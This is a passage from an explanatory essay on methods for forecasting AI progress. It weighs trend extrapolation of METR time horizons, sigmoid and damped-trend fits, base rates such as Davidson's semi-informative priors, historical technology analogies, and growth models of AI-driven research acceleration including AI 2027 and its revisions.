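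The blogger Nostalgebraist broke the ECI trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The slope for the best models roughly doubled in 2024, but most of that increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company got a single boost when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and that people are wrong to see the later speedup as a sign that AI now speeds up its own development. A single boost would leave progress on a steeper but straight line, while feedback from AI research could keep making the line steeper. The overall index can't distinguish between these explanations because it follows whichever company is ahead.

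### Exponential or sigmoid?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a levelling-off just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. On this curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that.

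Their curve implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. A sigmoid of this type reaches exactly half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 was released two months after the turning point, and METR estimated its horizon at 3 hours, so half the ceiling should be no more than about 3 hours and the whole ceiling no more than about 6. Later models have exceeded that ceiling. By Lee's figures, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 6 hours in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours by February. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours. But Claude Mythos had a horizon of just over 3 hours at the stricter 80 percent success rate, and its 50 percent horizon must be longer, probably by several times.

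How Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain the failure. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a half-hour error on a recent model outweighed any error on early models, whose horizons were a few seconds long. The sigmoid therefore depended mostly on a handful of models from 2024 and 2025, whose horizons happened to lie close to a straight line. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight.

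Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to produce a reliable one themselves, and their second model shows this better than their first. It treats an AI model's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology takes off as the previous one levels off, but that it flattens after the last one. Kurzweil saw computing hardware the same way, except that he was confident a new technology would always arrive in time.

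In this version, progress from base models passed its turning point in November 2024, and progress from reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's series stopped in May, before the two forecasts diverge, so it can't show which is right. OpenAI's loss record is a partial check, and it is consistent with base models improving little between 2023 and 2025 while reasoning supplied most of the gains. But since February 2026 the loss has fallen faster than ever before, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting plateau in base models.

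Nobody could have settled this earlier by fitting curves more carefully. A sigmoid with ceiling L and growth rate k is

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the turning point. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as the exponential Le^(k(t − t₀)), and the shortfall has a simple size. When the sigmoid has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, it is 5 percent below the exponential. At 20 percent of the ceiling, it is 20 percent below. Errors in the measurements easily hide gaps like these, given that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. If the true horizon were 5 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours and a ceiling of 10,000 hours would predict nearly identical data up to that point. The warning would also be short. With an initial doubling time of 131 days, a sigmoid goes from 5 percent of its ceiling to the turning point in about 18 months.

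Scores on an ordinary test must level off, because no model can get more than 100 percent. The time horizon has no such limit, and some forecasters expect it to grow faster than exponentially. The usual reason, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Which curve forecasters choose therefore depends on what they believe about the causes of progress, such as how long spending can grow or whether another advance like reasoning is coming.

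### Damped trends

Forecasters in business and economics face the same choice with much more evidence about what usually happens. Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised contests known as the M-competitions. Participants receive a large number of real series with the most recent values removed, forecast the missing values, and learn which methods came closest. One of the steadiest performers is the *damped trend*, which Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced in 1985. It assumes that growth will continue but shrink by a fixed proportion each period:

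forecast for h periods ahead = current level + b(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Here b is the latest trend per period and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the formula gives a straight line.

The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series, mostly from business, finance, economics and demography. A standard trend method had an average error of about 13.8 percent, and its damped version had about 12.7 percent. The undamped trend did slightly worse than assuming no change apart from the seasons, which had an error of about 13.6 percent.

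Light damping greatly reduces the growth forecast from a fast exponential trend. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days and a forecaster damps the trend in its logarithm with φ = 0.9 per quarter, the forecast growth over two years is about 12-fold instead of 48-fold. This is slightly less than the slow trend gives without damping. Total forecast growth can never exceed about 77-fold.

Whether to damp AI trends depends on which other series they resemble. The competitions show that trends in a typical economic series tend to fade, so someone who knew nothing else about AI would be wise to damp. But few of those series resemble AI, and most of the forecasts covered short periods. AI is more like the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, where an undamped trend worked reasonably well for about a decade. Damping would also have made most AI forecasts from 2023 worse, since Epoch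 AI found that three of its four measures then sped up. AI records are too short to estimate φ from them alone, so choosing a value takes judgement. Forecasters can at least give results with and without damping, to show how much depends on the trend continuing without slowing.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at least passably. But he argues that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks that it can't do at all yet, which have no trend to extend.

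His evidence is a series of past mistakes. In 2013, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over only tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Later in the decade, when the leading systems classified images and predicted outcomes, economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics. People who extrapolated from each generation of systems expected better versions of those systems.

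Item response theory has the same limitation. If every model fails a task, the results show that the task is beyond all of them, but not how far beyond. A test on which all models score zero adds nothing to a trend until a model solves some of it. METR's horizon and the ECI therefore track progress on tasks that people could already write and mark, and that they expected at least some models to solve.

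For the remaining tasks, Erdil again compares AI with the human brain. He estimates that developers already have as much computing power as the brain uses and, for most tasks, as much data as a person learns from, so they lack only an equally good algorithm. He estimates that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and that developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He spreads the probability of success evenly over the powers of ten between the developers' total and evolution's. If developers use a thousand times more operations by 2030, they will cover three of the roughly 15 remaining powers of ten, which gives them about a 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true figure is considerably higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

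This calculation covers abilities that no trend line can cover, but its inputs are much weaker. The 20 percent comes almost entirely from spreading the probability evenly, a choice that no observation before 2030 could show to be wrong. METR's trend can be badly wrong too, but a forecaster would find out within a year or two if somebody kept measuring. Erdil's examples are still a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts built only on present tests. They are a weaker reason to prefer his own number, because even if trends miss new abilities, we still don't know when those abilities will arrive.

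## Can history supply a base rate?

Forecasters have no trend line for an ability that no AI system has yet shown, but they can still ask how often comparable things have happened. The answer depends on which past cases they treat as comparable. Railway and dam planners can look at hundreds of finished projects, while AI forecasters have to choose between comparisons with inventions, mathematical problems and industrial revolutions.

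### Reference classes for large projects

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Planners collect data on finished projects similar to their own, work out how far each went over its estimated cost, and raise their estimate accordingly. Suppose that half of past railways overran by 30 percent or less and four-fifths by 60 percent or less. A government that accepts an even chance of exceeding its budget adds 30 percent to the engineers' estimate, and one that accepts only a one-in-five chance adds 60 percent.

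The correction is useful because overruns are large and usually go in the same direction. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, cites average cost overruns of 40 percent for rail, 73 percent for information technology, 96 percent for dams and 157 percent for the Olympic Games. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg describes the first practical use of the method, on British transport projects including London's Crossrail. Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021).

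Most of the tests that Cantarelli and colleagues review favour the method, with limits. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but simple regression did better once detailed estimates existed. In another study, it beat rival methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain.

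Planners also have to decide how broad the reference class should be. A broad class such as "road projects" includes many cases that differ widely, while a narrow one such as "mountain tunnels on two-lane roads" includes similar cases but perhaps only four. Planners can at least test each choice against projects whose final cost they know. Nobody can do this for AGI, because no project to build it has finished.

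### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning applies to something that has never happened. Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance q of producing AGI, and that at the outset every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, so after n failures each value of q gets that much weight. The average value of q, which is the chance of success next year, is then

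∫q(1 − q)ⁿ dq / ∫(1 − q)ⁿ dq = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied this to AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI to 1956, so by 2020 the field had gone 64 years without achieving AGI, and the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80 percent. That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

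Davidson thought this was far too high because of the probabilities the rule gives at the start of research. With n = 0, it gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent. These probabilities were unreasonable in 1956, given how long ambitious research usually takes.

His solution is easiest to see with imaginary trials. Laplace's rule gives the same answer as a forecaster who starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, adds the n real failures, and takes successes as a share of all trials, which is 1/(2 + n). Davidson keeps the one success but adds more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, and after n real failures it is 1/(300 + n). In general, if p is the chance of success in the first trial, the chance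 in the next trial after n failures is

1/(1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p = 1/2. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure, as before, gives the chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

m/(1/p + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for p was 1/300. The table applies it in 2020, when he made his forecast, and again in 2026:

| | Seen in 2020 | Seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
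| Years of failure since 1956 | 64 | 70 |
| Chance of AGI in the next year | 1/364 = 0.275% | 1/370 = 0.270% |
| Years left until 2036 | 16 | 10 |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 16/379 = 4.2% | 10/379 = 2.6% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 falls almost entirely because fewer years are left. A 16-year forecast made in 2026 still gives 4.2 percent. Someone who never expected quick success learns little from six more years of failure, or from the first 64, which lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against its arrival soon. A forecaster who uses this method and gets well below 4 percent must have assumed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

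The formula also leaves out everything that happened in AI between 2020 and 2026, except that nobody built AGI. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems fell far short of AGI. As of 2026, after the progress described in the last section, the omission more plausibly makes them too low.

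### Choosing the first-year chance

Everything now depends on p, and Davidson used reference classes to choose it. The most relevant one, in his view, was technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 such efforts that had succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and then allowed for the fact that a list of successes leaves out the failures. The table shows what several of his values imply:

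| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036, seen in 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of scientific fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Goals of scientific fields, conservative | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Goals of scientific fields, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

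The class with the best data, mathematical conjectures, is the least relevant. Mathematicians have solved about one in 170 of the open conjectures in the sample each year, but Davidson doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He called all of these arguments weak and wrote that he chose the classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant.

The date when counting starts matters less. If p is 1/300, counting from 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing power became affordable, raises the 2020 forecast from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Counting from 1650, when philosophers first tried to represent reasoning with symbols, lowers it to 2.3 percent.

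A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the report, objected that the "first trial" has no clear meaning and therefore no sensible probability. The formula also implies that researchers were more likely to build AGI in 1957 than in any later year, which is odd. Davidson tested a version in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, making early success very unlikely, and kept the chance of success within the first century the same. The forecast for 2036 then rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two breakthroughs and to 6.9 percent with a hundred, because probability moved from the early decades to the later ones. The odd starting assumption therefore has a limited effect on forecasts made decades later, but this result doesn't make p any easier to choose.

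### Counting researchers or computing power

Counting calendar years gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, so Davidson tried counting research effort instead. Each 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years became one trial, based on a standard equation for research output that the next section discusses. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so each year of AI research counted as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. In the formula, n becomes about 160 and m about 40, which gives 40/499, or 8 percent by 2036. If research kept growing at that rate, the chance by 2036, calculated in 2026, would be about 5 percent.

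When he measured progress by computing power, he counted each 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run as a trial. To convert research into compute, he used the same study of image classifiers as Cotra. In that study, research effort had roughly doubled while efficiency doubled between five and six times, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute. This gave a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest run that year cost $100 million, and 13 percent if it cost $100 billion. Comparisons with brains and evolution raised his central estimate to 15 percent.

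Developers have gone through these trials much faster than he assumed. Under his other assumptions, a $100 million run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, not much more than Grok 4 had used by 2025. Measured in powers of ten, Grok 4 was halfway from GPT-3, the largest run he knew of, to his $100 billion run. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would cover the other half by about 2030. The formula gives about a 6 percent chance of AGI over that half.

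With the same reference class and the same p, the probability of AGI, seen from 2026, is 2.6 percent by 2036 if the forecaster counts years and about 6 percent by 2030 if they count compute. Davidson also relied on judgement when he gave years, researchers and compute equal weight and put a further 10 percent on AGI being impossible. In 2021 his overall estimate was 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

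### How often does technology jump?

History can also supply a base rate for sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measured jumps by how many years of ordinary progress they contained. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

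They examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Twenty contained at least one sudden jump worth ten years' progress or more. Many of these jumps came from patchy data, but ten events caused a jump of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump each year. At that rate, someone who followed a hundred measures of AI for ten years would expect to see one. The true rate for similar technologies is probably lower, because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

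Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. The image classifier AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of trend, but that trend was based on only two earlier years of contest results.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looks at what caused the largest jumps. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy and released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. This jump happened because aircraft, which had been improving since 1903, could now fly far enough to cross the ocean, not because they had suddenly become faster. A forecaster who followed both range and speed could have predicted it. AI could produce similar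 jumps. If companies let an AI system work unsupervised only once its error rate falls below some level, a steady decline in errors could lead to a sudden increase in use.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If the growth rate had been rising, as the records of British warships suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. AI forecasters who disagree about the shape of the trend will disagree about whether a new model breaks from it.

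### Electricity and "normal technology"

To forecast AI's effect on society, many economists look to *general-purpose technologies*, which spread through most industries and lead to further inventions. Their favourite example is electricity, because its benefits took so long to appear. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories (figures from the economic historian Paul David, summarised in Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*). Manufacturing productivity growth did not accelerate sharply until the 1920s.

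Factory design explains much of the delay. As Newport describes in *On the Dynamo and Email*, a large steam engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to machines packed closely around them. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the work. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, adds that owners needed new skills and business models, and puts the delay at nearly half a century.

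The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they still expect a large effect. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products adopted, which requires people to learn new habits and organisations and laws to change. In their later guide to the essay, they stress that this forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Better models would not remove the obstacles, because most of them lie outside the technology. For example, American air traffic control still uses equipment from the mid-20th century, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

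The guide also warns against treating access as adoption. Almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day. Use of reasoning rose sharply when OpenAI made GPT-5 choose between models automatically. The increase supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that products matter as much as models. It also shows that a software barrier to adoption can disappear in a day.

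The usual reply to the comparison with electricity is that factory owners had to put up new buildings, while an AI system reaches anyone with a computer and an internet connection. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) finds that the productivity gains from computing came faster and were larger than the early gains from steam, and concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technology. If the delay shrinks with each major technology, electricity's forty or fifty years is too long an estimate for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably sped up adoption slightly, but argue that it removes only one of several steps.

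AI might also help with its own adoption, which an electric motor could not do. A reader who commented on *AI as Normal Technology* asked what would happen if AI reduced the organisational bottlenecks that the paper's forecast relies on. AI could, for instance, rewrite a company's old software or train its staff, but it can't grant itself a medical licence or settle who is liable for its mistakes. The argument therefore supports faster adoption in lightly regulated office work more than in hospitals or courts. The same reader asked what evidence would refute the thesis if both fast and slow adoption count as normal. A large rise in productivity across the economy within a few years would contradict the paper's prediction of "decades".

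### Is there a neutral way to choose?

Economists disagree about the right comparison even when they agree that AI is an ordinary technology. Paul Krugman considers electricity a good example but would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technology, and to the boom that computers brought in the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo led to new inventions across the economy, and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries, so their effects lasted longer.

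Others reject all of these comparisons. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the central issue is AI's potential to improve itself, which no earlier technology had. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that self-improvement would not remove the outside obstacles to building and using AI. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a forum post about the history of invention, argues that anyone can find any pattern in history by picking the right technology.

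No formula settles the choice of reference class, because every technology belongs to many classes, and deciding which similarities matter requires a theory of what drives the outcome. Forecasters can still rule out some choices. They can test a class on known outcomes, as Farmer and Lafond did with the cost records of 53 technologies. This works for prices and adoption rates, where there are many past cases and new data on AI soon arrive. They can also check what the same reasoning implies for other technologies. Davidson considered what would follow if every ambitious technology now under development had the same first-year chance of success as AGI. High values implied an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade, and he took this as a reason to keep the chance below about 1/100.

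A reference class is also more useful when it matches the event being forecast. Electricity is evidence about how long employers take to reorganise their work, but little evidence about when a laboratory will build AGI. Davidson's scientific fields are evidence only about the second question. Someone can accept both kinds of evidence, though this is harder if AGI can reorganise companies as well as people can. The closest precedents would then be the few changes that transformed work and society altogether. Davidson assumed there had been two, and conceded that perhaps neither was comparable to AGI.

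## What do models of economic growth add?

A trend line forecasts well as long as whatever caused past progress keeps working in the same way. AI may break this condition, because it can do some of the research that improves AI. If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, a line fitted to years when people did nearly all the work will be too low. The line could also be too high, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and progress will slow if the remaining ones get harder more quickly than AI gets better at finding them.

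Economists met the same problem in modeling whole economies, because technology makes countries richer, which lets them pay for more research. The standard growth model of the 1950s left out this feedback. Like a trend line, it had technology improving at a steady rate without explaining why. In 1990 Paul Romer added research to the model as a source of new technology, and in 1995 Charles Jones changed it to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Many AI forecasters now build on Jones's version.

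### The idea production equation

Tadepalli writes the equation as

dA/dt = δR^λA^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For AI, it can stand for how much useful work developers get from a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- **R** is research effort, such as the number of researchers, human or artificial.
- **λ** allows for duplicated work and lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only 1.5-fold.
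- **β** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a given effort would always raise A by the same percentage. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as A rises.
- **δ** is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. This changes if AI can do the research. Suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling A also doubles R. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

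Forecasters call the ratio λ/β the *returns* to research, which is roughly how many times technology doubles when research effort doubles. In this simple loop, progress speeds up if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. In both of these cases λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling | β = 0.3, returns of 2 | β = 0.9, returns of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
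| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 27.6 months |
| All five | 41 months | 95 months |

With returns of 2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 64 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point, perhaps when developers run short of chips or data. AI also keeps improving with returns of 0.67, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The two records are identical for the first year and only five months apart after two doublings, so a forecaster with a short record has to get an estimate of the returns from another source.

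### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of research effort with its results in chips, crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year.

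The equation doesn't imply that AI research must slow down too. While effort in the chip industry doubled about four times, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so the returns were around 5. Better chips did not add to the number of chip designers, so progress in chips did not run away. For the US economy as a whole, the economists' estimate of β implies returns of only about 0.3.

Estimates for software lie between these extremes. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1. The returns to software may therefore be above or below 1, the threshold between speeding up and fading.

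### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

The simple loop starts with AI already doing all of the research. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the successor to Cotra's model, models automation as gradual. His central guess was that, with the algorithms of the time, AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations to train, and AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take about 10,000 times fewer. As developers advance from the lower level to the higher one, AI takes over more of the work of designing chips, improving software and producing everything else. The model has separate idea production equations for hardware and software.

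Davidson's median for what he calls takeoff, the time from 20 percent to 100 percent automation, was about three years. The size of the gap matters at least as much to this result as the feedback does. At recent growth rates, about fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years without any feedback. No measurement establishes whether the gap is a hundredfold, 10,000-fold or a millionfold.

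Models of this kind also need an assumption about bottlenecks. If AI does half the tasks in a project almost instantly, people still have to do the other half. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Take a process with two equally important inputs and increase one of them tenfold:

- With an elasticity of 1, output rises 3.2-fold, and it can rise without limit.
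- With an elasticity of 0.61, output rises 2.1-fold, and it can never rise more than about threefold.
- With an elasticity of 0, output doesn't rise at all.

Tadepalli takes the middle value from GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025. Its form comes from the integrated assessment models of climate economics, such as William Nordhaus's DICE. In DICE, the economy emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming damages the economy. In GATE, investment pays for chips and software research, which increase the computing power available to AI. A curve converts that computing power into the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

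Joining the parts keeps a forecast consistent, because a forecaster can't assume that spending on AI will grow fivefold a year for a decade without also asking where the money will come from. But investors in GATE know in advance what their money will buy, and in its default run they spend far more on AI from the start than real investors did in 2025. The curve relating computing power to automation is also a guess, since no economy has gone through even the middle of it. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test such models as severely as they test climate and macroeconomic models, by challenging the main assumptions, publishing how much each one matters and comparing predictions with outcomes.

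### AI 2027 and its successors

The most widely discussed forecast of this kind is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and far surpasses humans by the end of that year. One of the models behind it extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizon to the point where AI could replace the best programmers. In a large share of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before.

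In June 2025, titotal attacked this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. As in the accelerating case above, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. Starting from 15 minutes, it reaches a month of work (about 167 hours) in 28 months. Starting from a thousandth of that, less than one second, it takes 39 months. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would delay the result by 45 months instead of 11. The curve therefore produces a date within a few years almost regardless of what AI can do today.

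Lifland accepted that the model had errors, corrected some of them and defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that people can carry on with a project for as long as it takes, so an AI's horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially if the AI is to match them. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10 percent is the right figure.

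AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of the year with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point. The new model represents the feedback explicitly. AI speeds up coding and improves *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and both make the software more efficient. Once AI does the research, better taste alone can accelerate progress if taste doubles often enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This acceleration happened in 38 percent of simulations with Lifland's inputs.

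The forecast was still sensitive to the choice of curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing only the parameter for faster-than-exponential growth could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give a narrower range.

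By August 2026, the forecasters largely agreed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists "huge weaknesses" of the method, including disagreement about the curve and doubt about what time horizon, if any, would mark the Automated Coder. It adds forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters find how quickly uplift minus 1 has been doubling and extend that trend. For example, if engineers now work three times as fast with AI, uplift minus 1 is 2. Two doublings would raise it to 8, so engineers would work nine times as fast.

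| Date | What changed | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model, less help from AI before full automation of coding | Full automation of coding three to five years later |
| April 2026 | Faster doubling time, shorter horizon required | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added | Slightly earlier |
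| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | AI able to replace human AI researchers likely in 2027 |

The April change came partly from data and partly from opinion. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the horizon's doubling time after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. The horizon an Automated Coder would need is a matter of judgement, since nobody has built one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

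### Which inputs are measured?

Tadepalli's model is useful here because it comes with a source for every input. Tadepalli uses it to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people. For that to happen, AI must take over the remaining research tasks fast enough, or human work will be the bottleneck. It must also become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because the same chips have to cover more work as it takes on new tasks.

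| Input | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | Measured from laboratories' headcounts |
| Growth in the time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | Measured on METR's software tasks |
| Growth in efficiency at a fixed task | 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5 to 7.5) | Measured, but the sources disagree widely |
| Share of horizon growth due to better software | 46 percent | Inferred by separating out the effect of training compute |
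| Research work that each doubling of the horizon automates | 60 percent of what remains | Assumed from the lengths of 96 METR test tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83) | Guessed, with GATE's value as the starting point |

With the central values, the returns are 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of draws. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of runaway progress, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, most of which comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. The model also leaves out the computing power developers need for experiments and training.

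Better data could make this forecast much better. Knowing just the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. AI companies have the records needed to measure that rate, but the forecast's main figure for it comes from the falling prices of a small set of openly available models, combined with three estimates from training.

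### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to such records. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

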